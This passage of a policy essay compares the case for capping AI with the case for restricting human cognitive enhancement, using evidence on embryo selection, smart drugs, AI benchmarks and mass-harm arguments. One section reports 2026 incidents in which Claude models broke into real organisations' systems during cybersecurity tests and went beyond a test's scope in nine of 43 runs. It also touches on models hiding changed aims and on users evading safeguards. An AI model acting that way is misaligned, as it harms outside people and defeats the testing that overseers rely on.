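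This looks like a relevant difference, but it concerns only part of the problem. It doesn't make enhancement cheaper or a race less wasteful, and it protects people only from someone who wants to use the enhanced, not from the enhanced themselves. If a ruling family enhanced only its own children, those children would own their abilities and might be willing to use them to stay in power.

Owning one's ability can protect a person less than it seems to, even against an outside boss. A state that ran a breeding programme could choose the embryos, raise the children and decide where they worked, and it might also try to select for obedience. The adults could still think for themselves, and any of them might defect, but refusing could be very dangerous. Stalin's government, for example, forced imprisoned engineers, including the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev, to work on military projects.

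Implants could weaken the difference further. Veit suggests that employers might pay for enhancements, but an employer that owned an implant or its software could switch it off when the worker resigned. The worker could still refuse an order, but would lose the enhanced ability by doing so. Sparrow imagines someone who never learns to read because an implant connects them directly to the internet. If the maker closes and the implant stops working, that person is worse off than if they had never had the implant. A maker still in business could exploit the same dependence by threatening to withdraw support. The supplier of a drug that users couldn't safely stop taking would have similar power. Nobody can repossess an edited genome, so genetic enhancement leaves people freer in this respect than an implant does.

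The difference is smallest for openly released models, which anyone can download and run. No company can take such a model back or decide who may use it. A student could own a copy much as an enhanced person owns their talent. But the student might run one copy on a borrowed machine while a government ran a million in its data centres, so ownership of chips could concentrate power even if nobody owned the model.

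The difference is therefore largest between a closed AI model and a genetically enhanced person in a free society. That comparison gives some support to capping AI while allowing enhancement, but much less if the enhancement is an implant that remains under a company's control.

### A cap or wider access

Whether concentration of power supports a cap depends on which of these worries someone has. Unequal access is mostly a reason to make the technology cheaper and more widely available. A ban would also make people more equal, but only by denying the technology to those who would have benefited. A positional race is a reason for a limit that binds everyone, since giving more people the enhancement would only keep the race going.

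Rule by a small group is harder to prevent because both concentrated and widespread access carry risks. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay about Claude Mythos, expects similar offensive capabilities to reach competitors and eventually open models. The essay argues that fewer people could then cause serious political disruption, because a small group would need less time and expertise to attack important digital infrastructure. Wider access would prevent a monopoly, but it would also let many more groups attempt such disruption.

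The type of cap also matters. A ban on releasing very capable models would let only the companies that built them use them, which could concentrate power further. A ban on training them avoids this, although it might preserve the lead of whoever was ahead when it began. People who fear a small ruling group should therefore prefer limits on training to limits on release, or demand strong checks on internal use. For example, a company could require several people to approve any high-stakes use of its best model and let outside auditors read the logs. A government could buy military AI from several suppliers so that no one person commanded all of it.

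If the state exempted itself from a ban on strong cognitive enhancement, for example so that the army could enhance its officers, the ban would help create the ruling elite it was meant to prevent. An AI cap that bound companies but not intelligence agencies would have the same flaw, and agencies using AI would not face the army's risk that enhanced officers might refuse an order.

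## Unpredictable effects, and how large and fast each change is

Some people who want to hold back very capable minds argue that the effects of making a mind much more capable are too hard for anyone to foresee, and that this is itself a reason not to do it. When they presented their reversal test, Bostrom and Ord replied that surprises can also be good. So the argument needs some account of which bad surprises are likely, how large they could be, and whether anyone would have time to respond.

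"Unpredictable" can refer to several problems. A change may have side effects, as when a drug that sharpens attention also disturbs sleep. It may take a mind to a level of ability that nobody has observed, where evidence about ordinary clever people no longer applies. It may also alter what the mind wants, so that a researcher who sought enhancement to cure a disease loses interest in curing it. AI raises the same problems. Training a model to write better software might make it less truthful. A new model is often the first to reach its level of ability, and training may give it aims that its developers never intended.

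Long trials are a good way to find side effects, but they help less with the other problems. A trial at one level may not show what happens at the next, and a mind whose aims have changed may have reasons to hide the change.

### Why evolution has not already done it

People can guess at some of an enhancement's side effects before any trial by asking why, if the change would be so good for us, we haven't already evolved it. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2009) proposed this heuristic, and *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) updated it. Evolution produced a brain that no engineer can match and that doctors often fail even to repair. If nobody can explain why an apparent improvement hasn't evolved, it probably has a hidden drawback.

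One good explanation, which Bostrom and Ord also used, is that circumstances have changed. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy (about 60% in newborns). A slightly larger brain could have been fatal when food was scarce, and a big head could kill mother and baby during birth. With plentiful food and caesarean sections, the same change might now be tolerable.

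Another is that evolution couldn't have produced the change. It can't make silicon chips, and it gets stuck wherever every small step reduces fitness, even if a big step would increase it. It is also slow. Bostrom and colleagues cite a calculation that a recessive mutation that improves fitness by 0.1% would take 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it, or about 230,000 years at 25 years per generation.

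The remaining explanation is that evolution selected for something other than what we want. Contraception reduces reproduction, which explains why we never evolved a way to switch fertility off at will. The lack of that ability therefore gives us no reason to suspect that contraception has a hidden drawback for its users.

Modafinil does less well on this test. It keeps people awake, and although we no longer need sleep to save energy, sleep has other functions that scientists understand poorly, so Bostrom and colleagues advise caution. The heuristic can therefore help sort enhancements into more and less suspicious ones, but it can't show that any of them is safe. A plausible evolutionary explanation is easy to invent, and even a true one removes only one reason to expect a hidden drawback.

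*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* calls a similar constraint "Algernon's law" and lists ways around it that could produce much larger gains. For example, evolution can remove harmful mutations only up to a point, so scientists might increase intelligence by selecting against them more strongly than evolution did.

The same question is much less useful for AI. If nobody has already built a model as capable as the next one, that is usually because the chips or algorithms didn't exist, and we can't infer anything about hidden drawbacks from that.

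### Genes that affect several traits

A gene can have good effects on one trait and bad effects on another. For example, the ε4 variant of the gene for apolipoprotein E raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but makes childhood diarrhoea less common and may protect the developing brain. Parents who chose it for its early benefits might not see the harm for decades. A gene's effect can also depend on the other copy a person inherits. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, while two cause a serious blood disease.

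Scientists know about these genes because their effects are large. A genetic score for intelligence adds up the small effects of very many variants, any of which might have other effects that nobody has measured. Susan Klugman, a medical geneticist, told Michigan Public (2026) that parents who select an embryo for one trait may unknowingly select for a disease as well. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, a study of breast cancer scores, notes that the long-term effects of such screening on children's health are unknown.

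Some results suggest that researchers don't fully understand what the scores measure. A child's genes can affect the child directly, and the parents' genes can also affect the child through the home. One would expect genes that raise a child's IQ directly to be linked to homes that raise it too. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* describes an analysis of the UK Biobank, a large store of health and genetic data, in which the two effects had a correlation of about −0.59. The essay suggests that this result may come from an unidentified distortion in the data, rather than from genes that help children directly and harm them through their parents. The same distortion could also affect the scores that parents use.

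Trade-offs can occur without any change to genes. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes an experiment by Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh, who applied a weak electric current to people's heads while they learned about numbers. Stimulating one area of the brain helped people learn but made the new knowledge less automatic. Stimulating another area had the opposite effects.

Side effects like these mostly harm the person who receives the enhancement. They are a strong reason for careful trials, particularly when that person is an embryo and can't consent, but a much weaker reason for everyone else to be afraid. A side effect in an AI model can more easily harm people who never chose to use it. So equal ignorance about side effects can justify a stricter limit on AI than on enhancement, unless the enhancement changes how people treat others.

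### The lack of data at the extremes

Researchers build a genetic score by comparing the genomes of many people, almost none of whom have exceptional ability. In a study of 300,000 people whose IQs follow the usual bell curve, about 400 will have an IQ above 145, about ten will have one above 160, and probably nobody will have one above 175. So a prediction for someone with an IQ of 200 relies on genetic effects estimated in people with ordinary scores. Researchers usually also assume that each variant adds the same amount no matter how many others the person has. That assumption could be roughly true near the average but badly wrong for a genome unlike any that has existed.

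People who already have IQs of 130 to 150 are better evidence about the effects of strong enhancement, though someone who reached 150 through genetic selection might differ from someone who got there by chance.

People could also look for evidence that intelligence changes what a person wants. A commenter on *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* suggests studying puberty, when new desires appear. If greater intelligence makes desires develop in strange ways, clever teenagers should differ from their peers more in these new desires than in the ones they had as small children. Comparing twins might also help. Such studies would be cheap, but even a reassuring result would apply only to the normal range of intelligence.

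Each new frontier AI model is by definition more capable than any earlier one, so developers have no equivalent of the people with IQs of 150 who already exist. But they can run the new model thousands of times before releasing it, which nobody can do with a new kind of person.

### What happened in cybersecurity tests in 2026

Some of those test runs have themselves caused harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to released models. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the test and connected them to the internet.

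Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some relevant transcripts, and the company didn't discover the remaining incident, which happened in January, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in a separate test of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and that its actions affected real people and organisations. So the same model can behave acceptably in most runs and badly in others. If the true rate was nine in 43, a tester who stopped after ten runs would have had about a 10% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs has about a 96% chance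 of not appearing in 43 runs, but it would occur about 1,000 times in a million runs.

It is less clear whether these incidents show anything new about the models' goals. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems with the models before, but it didn't foresee their effect when a test was less isolated than everyone thought. An overeager human security tester could also break into the wrong company, so the incidents don't prove that AI is uniquely unpredictable. But they weaken the claim that developers can safely discover how a new model behaves by testing it.

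### How much smart drugs help

The larger a change is, the further it can take a mind from what people already understand. Drugs produce small changes. In *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020) combined the results of 47 studies of people who were not short of sleep. Modafinil improved performance by an average of 0.12 standard deviations, and methylphenidate, the drug in Ritalin, by 0.21. They found no effect for d-amphetamine, another stimulant.

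An effect of 0.21 means that a typical person on the drug would do better than about 58% of people on a placebo, instead of 50%. If the same effects applied to IQ, modafinil would add about two points and methylphenidate about three. This conversion is rough, because the studies tested particular abilities after people took the drug, and some improved more than others. For example, methylphenidate improved recall by 0.43. Even so, a 30-point gain is two standard deviations, or almost ten times the average effect of methylphenidate.

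The drugs may do even less for complicated tasks. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 young adults a puzzle in which they had to fill a knapsack with the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. Each person attempted it on methylphenidate, modafinil, dextroamphetamine and a placebo, in separate sessions at least a week apart. The drugs didn't significantly change the chance of finding the best solution, which was about 50%, but people's knapsacks were slightly less valuable on the drugs than on the placebo.

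On methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine, people spent longer on the puzzle and moved more items in and out. On all three drugs, each move added less value, apparently because people chose more randomly. People whose moves were better than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while those whose moves were worse tended to rise above it. Bowman and colleagues couldn't predict these effects from standard cognitive tests. The study was small and used one kind of puzzle, but it is a good example of an unpredictable side effect, because drugs that made people try harder also made their effort less effective.

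### How much embryo selection could add

Embryo selection produces a permanent change, but the gain from one round is small. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated how far the embryo with the best genetic score would exceed the average embryo of the same parents. One can reproduce their result fairly closely with this formula:

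gain in IQ points = 15 × *r* × 0.71 × *m*

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and *r* is the correlation between the genetic score and IQ. The 0.71 is one divided by the square root of two, and it adjusts for genetic scores varying less among siblings than in the whole population. *m* is how many standard deviations the best of a group is above the group's average, which is about 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for 1,000.

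The score that Karavani and colleagues tested explained 4.3% of the variation in IQ, so its correlation with IQ is the square root of 0.043, or about 0.21. With ten embryos, the gain is 15 × 0.21 × 0.71 × 1.54, or about 3.4 points. Their simulations gave about 3 points for ten embryos and 2.5 points for five. Five is a typical number of embryos from one cycle of IVF.

Better scores would help. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* assumes that a score of this type could explain at most 14% among siblings. *Embryo selection*, a more optimistic analysis, puts the limit for common genetic variants at 33%. The table applies the formula to both figures and to an imaginary score that predicts IQ perfectly.

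| Share of IQ variation that the score explains | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 3 points | 3 points | 7 points |
| 14% | 5 points | 6 points | 13 points |
| 33% | 7 points | 9 points | 20 points |
| 100% (impossible) | 12 points | 16 points | 34 points |

Selecting among ten embryos, even with a perfect score, would therefore fall far short of strong enhancement. More embryos help little, because the best of 1,000 is only about twice as far above average as the best of ten. The real gains may also be smaller, because partners tend to resemble each other genetically, which leaves less variation among their embryos.

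The result for any one child would remain very uncertain. Karavani and colleagues give an example in which using a much more accurate genetic score than the one they tested raises the expected IQ from 100 to 106. The child would have a 95% chance of an IQ between 88 and 125, and about a one in four chance of being below average. In 28 large families with adult children, they also found that the child with the highest genetic score for height was usually not the tallest.

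Scientists would need many rounds of selection or many edits to add 50 IQ points. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* gives the example of selecting a genome with a polygenic score ten standard deviations above average. If the correlation between score and IQ is a third, that would raise IQ by 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. But about half of the scores' predictive power comes from differences between families, according to a summary of *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities*. If the score in this example explains 12% of the variation in the population but only 6% among siblings, the gain falls to about 37 points. That would still be strong enhancement, if the estimates held for such an unusual genome.

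### How quickly AI capability is rising

AI has recently improved much faster. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the leading AI models scored under 1%. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup by November. A child from an embryo selected and transferred in March would have been a newborn at most by then.

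If the tasks in a test are about equally hard, a moderate improvement can turn failure on nearly all of them into success on most, so a rise from 1% to 79% doesn't mean that AI became 79 times as intelligent. An average over many tests is a better guide to overall progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on it in November, five points above the previous best. Epoch AI had found that the top score was rising by about 14 points a year, so five points is about four months of progress.

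Nobody can convert points on this index into IQ points, but AI is still clearly moving faster. A new model can reach users within months of the last one, while a selected embryo takes about 20 years to become an adult with perhaps a few extra IQ points.

Judging by the two AI measures, overall progress also seems easier to forecast than particular abilities. The index had risen fairly steadily, while performance on ARC-AGI-3 went from almost nothing to most of the test in eight months. This complicates planning for the next model, because the danger may come from one ability, such as hacking, rather than from the average.

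### The cost and speed of enhancing people

Millidge has estimated what it would take for enhancement to have effects as large as those people expect from AI. It would involve turning ordinary cells into eggs and sperm, selecting or editing the resulting embryos on a huge scale, and growing them in artificial wombs. Millidge guesses that each enhanced person would cost about $100,000, roughly the present price of IVF with a surrogate. At that price, a trillion dollars would pay for ten million people, about as many as are born in China in a year.

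That is a very rough guess, since several of the necessary technologies don't exist. Selecting among millions of embryos would cost more than ordinary IVF, but automation might reduce the cost. Millidge expects the technology to take 15 to 30 years. The first children would then need about 20 years to grow up and more time to solve important problems, so the largest effects would be at least 40 to 50 years away.

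Biology also limits how far enhancement could go. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* points out that it would be hard to make the brain much larger, whereas an AI company can add more chips. The stock of genetic variants that raise intelligence is also limited, and scientists who ran out of them would have to invent new ones. Experiments on people would be expensive and perhaps immoral or illegal.

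A slower technology allows more thought about each step, and governments would have years to notice a problem and write laws. A commenter in the same discussion says that people would take up genetic enhancement gradually and fairly visibly, and that some parents would want much more of it than others. Parents also couldn't control the results very precisely, because so much depends on chance and upbringing. The commenter therefore expects a broad range of abilities rather than two separate groups.

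### Whether these differences break the parity

Differences in speed, copying and ceilings all matter, but speed matters less when side effects take a long time to appear. Suppose clinics select 10,000 embryos a year for a variant that causes a mental illness at age 20. By the time the first cases appear, about 200,000 people will have the variant, and nobody can undo the selection. A company might install a faulty AI model in 200,000 offices in a day, but it could notice the fault within a week and withdraw the model.

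The important comparison is between how quickly a change spreads and how quickly people can detect and undo the damage. AI has an advantage when faults show up quickly, before they do much harm. It loses that advantage if the harm is sudden and permanent, or if the fault stays hidden. For example, Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident, even though it had the transcripts.

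Slow progress is an advantage when nobody has seen how people or AI models behave at higher levels of capability. If each generation of enhanced people is only a little more capable than the last, researchers can study one generation before anyone creates the next. AI companies can start training a new model before they understand the current one, but a rule could make them wait. This difference, like transition costs, is therefore mainly a reason to slow AI down.

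Copying an AI model makes its rare behaviour much more important. If the copies make a million decisions a day, a failure that occurs once in 1,000 decisions will happen about 1,000 times a day. No single enhanced person makes that many decisions, although thousands of children might share the same harmful genetic edit.

A ceiling on ability limits how bad a surprise can be. If biology kept everyone below the level of the cleverest people who have ever lived, we would have a fair idea of the worst that one enhanced person could do, though we would know less about what ten million could do together. AI must have physical limits too, but nobody knows where they are, and we have no reason to think they are close to the human level.

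These differences mean the parity doesn't hold for existing technologies, and they can be relevant even if they're temporary. A government can reasonably allow parents to seek three extra IQ points and still restrict AI models whose abilities may change greatly within a year.

But people who rely only on these differences can't promise to allow enhancement forever. They object to minds that improve too quickly to study, multiply before anyone finds their faults, and have no known upper limit. If enhanced humans came to fit that description, the same objection would apply to them, and the differences would no longer justify capping AI while allowing enhancement.

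### If enhancement became fast and unbounded

*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* describes a possible method of genetic enhancement in which scientists would carry out repeated rounds of selection on cells in a dish, making the equivalent of many generations' progress in a few months for roughly $100,000. The children would still grow up at the normal rate, so scientists could go far beyond the known human range without seeing how a single adult from any of the intermediate steps turned out.

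This would remove much of the safety of gradual change. Anyone who wants AI companies to study one model before they train a much stronger one should want a similar rule here. For example, a government could forbid scientists to aim for abilities far beyond any that doctors had observed in healthy adults. Scientists could then try to raise an average person's IQ by 30 points, but they would have to wait before aiming for an IQ of 200. The wait would be much longer than any delay now being discussed for AI, because people take so long to grow up.

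Brain emulation would be a harder case. Scientists would scan a human brain and simulate it on a computer, where they could try to improve it. An emulation could be a direct continuation of a human life, but it could also run faster than a brain, copy itself and grow larger than a skull allows. At 1,000 times normal speed, it would go through 1,000 years of thought in one year.

*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* regards emulation as riskier than genetic methods, partly because scientists would have to fill in details of the brain that they didn't understand. The parts of the brain most involved in values vary more in their structure and would be especially hard to model, so the emulation might not keep the scanned person's values. Even if it did at first, nobody knows how those values would change over the equivalent of several centuries. The usual reasons for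 expecting enhanced people to share our values would be much weaker for an emulation.

So people who would cap AI because of its speed, its ease of copying and its lack of a known ceiling should also be willing to limit brain emulation, even though it starts from a human being. Otherwise, they need another reason to treat the two differently, such as partiality for humanity or the rights of the emulated person. But if developers had to study each new AI model for as long as a child takes to grow up, these people would lose much of their reason for treating AI more strictly than genetic enhancement.

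## The capacity to cause mass harm

A very capable mind could be dangerous even if it changed slowly and wanted nothing unusual, because it could help one malicious person to kill a great many others. People give this reason both for capping AI and for restricting cognitive enhancement. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu worked out the enhancement version in detail in 2008. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes their summary, which goes roughly like this:

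1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. As science advances, ever smaller groups, and even single people, become able to harm millions, for example with nuclear or biological weapons. Cognitive enhancement would speed this up.
3. Very few people want to do this, but a huge population is bound to include some who do, unless humanity becomes much more moral.
4. Nobody can bring about so large a moral improvement now, and probably nobody will be able to soon.
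5. So scientific progress is bad in one respect, and cognitive enhancement makes it worse in that respect until effective moral enhancement exists.

They used "moral enhancement" to mean drugs, genetic changes or other interventions that would make people more altruistic and fair. They thought it should be compulsory if it ever became safe and effective, because those who need it most are least likely to volunteer.

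In this argument, if enhanced scientists discover an easy way to make a deadly virus, anyone who learns the method can use it, even without being enhanced. Keeping enhancement away from bad people therefore wouldn't be enough to prevent mass harm.

Suppose one person in 100 million wants to kill millions. In a world of eight billion, that is 80 people. If one person in 10,000 has the necessary skill, and skill has nothing to do with motive, there is about a 0.8% chance that at least one of the 80 has it. If progress gives the skill to one person in 100, the chance rises to about 55%.

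### Whether harming is easier than helping

Harris rejects the first step. A gunman killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007, but in 2009 an airline passenger helped stop a bomber on a flight carrying 290. Vaccination also ended smallpox, which by one estimate killed 300 to 500 million people in the 20th century.

Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, reply that chances to save many lives are rare and depend on somebody being in danger. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by driving into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. The campaign against smallpox took ten years and had to reach every country, whereas terrorists who released the virus in the major airports could start an epidemic much faster. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes a single card.

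They seem to be right about what one person can do. But far more people work on preventing epidemics than on causing them, and the defenders have more money. The first step supports the conclusion only if the attacker's easier task outweighs these advantages, and that probably depends on the weapon.

### The same argument about AI

The misuse case for limiting AI has the same form. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei's worry that unskilled and disturbed people might gain the most from AI that made mass killing easier. He would bet against a biological attack as soon as one became widely possible, but he worries about the risk across millions of people over several years.

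| Step | Cognitive enhancement | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is easier than protection | Spreading a virus is easier than vaccinating the world | The same |
| More people gain the means | Faster science produces easier methods | A model also gives its users expert help |
| A few people want to do harm | Some of them will learn the methods | Some of them will use the model |
| Restraints are too weak | Nobody can make everyone moral | Users may get round a model's safeguards |
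| Conclusion | A reason to wait for moral enhancement | A reason to wait for better safeguards |

Parents who choose an embryo for intelligence have no reason to think the child will want to kill anyone, whereas a model can help someone who already has a plan. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, the model doesn't need bad aims of its own, because it can do the damage by following instructions. An enhanced person would also still have to study virology for years, and people who do that usually have careers and colleagues they don't want to lose. AI might give the skill to people with no such ties. The capacity to cause mass harm is therefore a stronger reason to cap AI than to restrict enhancement.

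AI can be restrained in less controversial ways than enhanced people can, which counts in AI's favour. A company can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, and few people would object if a government required this of every model. Compulsory moral enhancement is much more controversial. Harris fears that it would take away people's freedom to do wrong, and therefore their virtue. Persson and Savulescu answer that enhanced people would act for the same reasons as the most moral people do today. A developer can add safeguards to a model without settling that dispute, but the safeguards have to work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5, which lacked the safeguards of its sister model Fable, posed too great a cyber risk for public release. If users could easily get round Fable's safeguards, it might pose serious risks too.

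Evidence is mixed on how much AI helps would-be attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI systems match or exceed experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. According to the report, the practical risk remains very uncertain because an attacker also needs materials and the relevant studies are hard to run. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes controlled studies that found limited evidence that general-purpose models added much to what people could already do with the internet. Results for laboratory tasks were mixed. Studies like these test particular models, so they can't rule out a larger effect from more capable ones.

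### What a halt would cost

Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, objects that holding back cognitive enhancement would also delay the proposed remedy, moral enhancement. Developing biological means of moral enhancement would take a great deal of research, which cognitively enhanced scientists could do faster.

Fenton also thinks that Persson and Savulescu undervalue the benefits of science. They compared scientific progress to a lottery that it would be "almost crazy" to enter, with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain. Fenton replies that the gain looks small only to people who already live well, and that someone facing disease or crop failure could gain a lot.

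Refusing enhancement could even put humanity's survival at risk. Fenton gives the example of climate change, which he says we will "almost certainly" fail to solve without enhancement. That seems too strong, because replacing coal plants depends more on money and political agreement than on new ideas. But the general point is sound, and it applies to AI as well. A cap that might prevent an engineered pandemic might also delay the vaccine for a natural one.

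Persson and Savulescu deny that they want to halt cognitive enhancement. They would let it speed up science and direct some of the research towards moral enhancement. They also stress that they had called progress worse only "in one respect". Their critics' misreading is partly understandable, because Persson and Savulescu wrote in 2008, in a passage Fenton quotes, that the continued growth of scientific knowledge "will be bad for us". On their later account, the argument gives only a pro tanto reason against cognitive enhancement.

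Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, suggest first cognitively enhancing the researchers who work on moral enhancement. Once those researchers succeeded, anyone else who wanted cognitive enhancement would have to accept moral enhancement too. An AI company could similarly reserve its most capable model for people who work on defences. The company could cut off a user who proved dangerous, but nobody could take back a permanent enhancement from a researcher who went to work on weapons.

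### Intelligence and the record of violence

In Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good*, the science journalist Ronald Bailey argues that the world has become less violent as people have become cleverer, the opposite of what one might expect if greater intelligence made mass killing more likely. England's annual murder rate fell from 24 per 100,000 people in 1300 to 0.6 in recent times. Americans gained about 22 IQ points between 1932 and 2002. The average number of ongoing international conflicts fell from six a year in the 1950s to less than one after 2000.

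These trends don't show that intelligence reduced violence, because people also became richer and states became better at keeping order. The IQ figures cover only 70 of the 700 years over which murder declined, and those 70 years include the Second World War and the invention of nuclear weapons. Bailey's figures end around 2010, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

We could learn little about the risk of rare catastrophes even from a perfect record of falling violence. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in every year from 1945 to 2010, the chance of avoiding one for the whole period would still have been about 52%. We should be similarly cautious about inferring that AI is safe from the fact that nobody has yet used it to kill millions.

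Greater intelligence might still make people behave better. Harris argues that racism usually rests on false beliefs, which clearer thinking can correct. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) argues that nobody can fully separate cognitive from moral enhancement, because a flourishing intellect requires certain moral goods. This may be true of most people, but the argument from mass harm is about exceptions, such as a clever fanatic whose accurate beliefs about viruses would make him more dangerous than a confused one.

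### Whether smarter people would make AI safer or more dangerous

The dispute now extends to whether enhanced people would reduce the danger from AI. *HIA and X-risk part 1*, by tsvibt, argues that human intelligence amplification (HIA) would reduce the risk that artificial general intelligence (AGI) kills everyone (X-risk). A companion essay, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, collects reasons to think it would increase that risk, though tsvibt doesn't believe all of them as stated. tsvibt works on enhancement and will probably continue. The argument in part 1 assumes that AGI would kill everyone unless somebody solved alignment first, which many AI researchers dispute.

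tsvibt agrees with Persson and Savulescu that harming is easier than helping, but draws the opposite conclusion. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, while healing the patient takes a surgeon's knowledge. If good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones, extra intelligence should help more with the good ones.

The conclusion depends on how much ability it takes to cause a catastrophe and how much it takes to prevent one. Suppose that causing one takes an IQ of 130, preventing one takes an IQ of 160, and everyone in a population of a million gains 30 points. The number of people able to prevent a catastrophe rises from about 32 to 23,000, a roughly 700-fold increase. The number able to cause one rises from about 23,000 to 500,000, which is only a 22-fold increase but adds far more people. tsvibt is right to welcome the change if a single good idea can protect everyone, but Persson and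 Savulescu are right to fear it if a single attacker can succeed before the defenders are ready.

tsvibt also expects enhancement to weaken the motive for building AGI. People wouldn't need to gamble on a machine to cure cancer if millions of geniuses were already working on it. And cleverer AI researchers might be quicker to see that their own work could kill them, although tsvibt admits that very smart people can talk themselves into false beliefs.

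Cognitive enhancement might speed up dangerous research more than efforts to control it. *HIA and X-risk part 2* distinguishes large training runs, which need data centres that a government can find, from theoretical work that people can do on ordinary computers. Theoretical work depends most on difficult ideas, so it would gain the most from cleverer people. Regulation depends more on persuading politicians and negotiating agreements, which takes time however clever the enhanced generation is. Alignment research might also gain less than research that makes AI more capable, because it offers fewer useful experiments and needs more patience and humility.

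This is a particular problem for anyone who wants to cap AI and enhance humans, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. A limit on compute would stop large training runs but not theoretical work, which enhanced researchers would be best at. If they found a way to build a dangerous system on a few ordinary computers, the limit would no longer protect anyone.

Another worry is that enhancement would make people more capable but no wiser, like a three-year-old given an adult's strength but no more self-control. One commenter on the essay points out that millions of people already have IQs above 145 and almost none of them work on the risk from AI. That is some evidence that intelligence doesn't bring good priorities, although most people, whatever their ability, work on what interests them or what pays.

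Unless somebody stops or greatly slows AI development, both sets of effects will probably come too late to have much influence on how the first AGI turns out. Another commenter guesses that large gains from enhancement are about 50 years away and expects AGI within 5 to 20 years. tsvibt replies that with a few hundred million dollars, scientists might have a method within 5 to 10 years, but the children would still have to grow up.

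### Capacity and conduct

All these arguments would restrict an ability because of what somebody might do with it. In *Yes, we can! But should we?*, Fekete (2026) objects to doing this to human minds, arguing that exceptional persuasiveness is not manipulation, just as physical strength is not assault. Threats, preparations for harm and harmful uses can justify intervention, but "mere possession" of a capacity can't justify it in the same way. Otherwise, Fekete warns, a government could restrict almost any capacity by imagining a bad enough use. Fekete has a commercial interest in neurotechnology as chief science officer of brain.space, which develops ways to measure and model brain activity but doesn't currently sell devices that stimulate the brain.

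The warning about imagined uses applies equally to AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports Amodei's view that the authorities should block or reverse the release of models that don't meet high safety standards. They could act before anyone misused the model.

But Fekete's main reason for the principle is that people have authority over their own lives (a form of what ethicists call cognitive liberty) and that their inner lives are not public property. This reason doesn't apply to a model without an inner life, and Fekete has argued elsewhere that digital computers can't have experiences. The company that owns the model has interests, but people's authority over their own minds doesn't include a right to keep any machine they like. So the principle doesn't forbid AI caps, though it might protect AI systems too if some turned out to be sentient. Fekete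 would still rather expand human abilities than halt AI development.

Governments already ban the possession of some objects without waiting for a threat. A private citizen who keeps a canister of nerve gas is breaking the law even if they never open it. Such bans make sense when waiting would be too dangerous. Suppose that each year one in a million of a country's 40 million drivers deliberately drives into a crowd and kills ten people, causing 400 deaths in total. Most people would still rather punish the killers than ban cars. But if each of those 40 drivers could kill a million people, it would be absurd to wait for them to act.

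Nerve gas is also easy to ban because it has almost no innocent uses. A capable AI model has many, so it is more like explosives, which governments allow under licence. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) proposes a definition of AI weaponization that covers a system's "objective immediate capability" to cause harm as well as its deliberate misuse. The definition can exclude a large model in benign use if there is no credible way to misuse it. A regulator using this definition would need evidence of a real danger, which partly answers Fekete's worry about imagined uses.

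The same definition, applied to people, would cover many virologists, who know how to make a dangerous pathogen. Governments control access to pathogens and laboratories rather than forbidding people to be virologists. They could do the same with enhanced virologists, and these controls would also hinder an attacker who relied on AI. The controls would do much less against a cyberattack, which may require only an ordinary computer.

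If one enhanced person could kill millions without using any material a government could control, Fekete's principle would be very hard to defend. A government would have a strong reason to stop anyone from creating such people, but it could not treat those who already existed the way it treats nerve gas.

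## Whose rights a limit restricts

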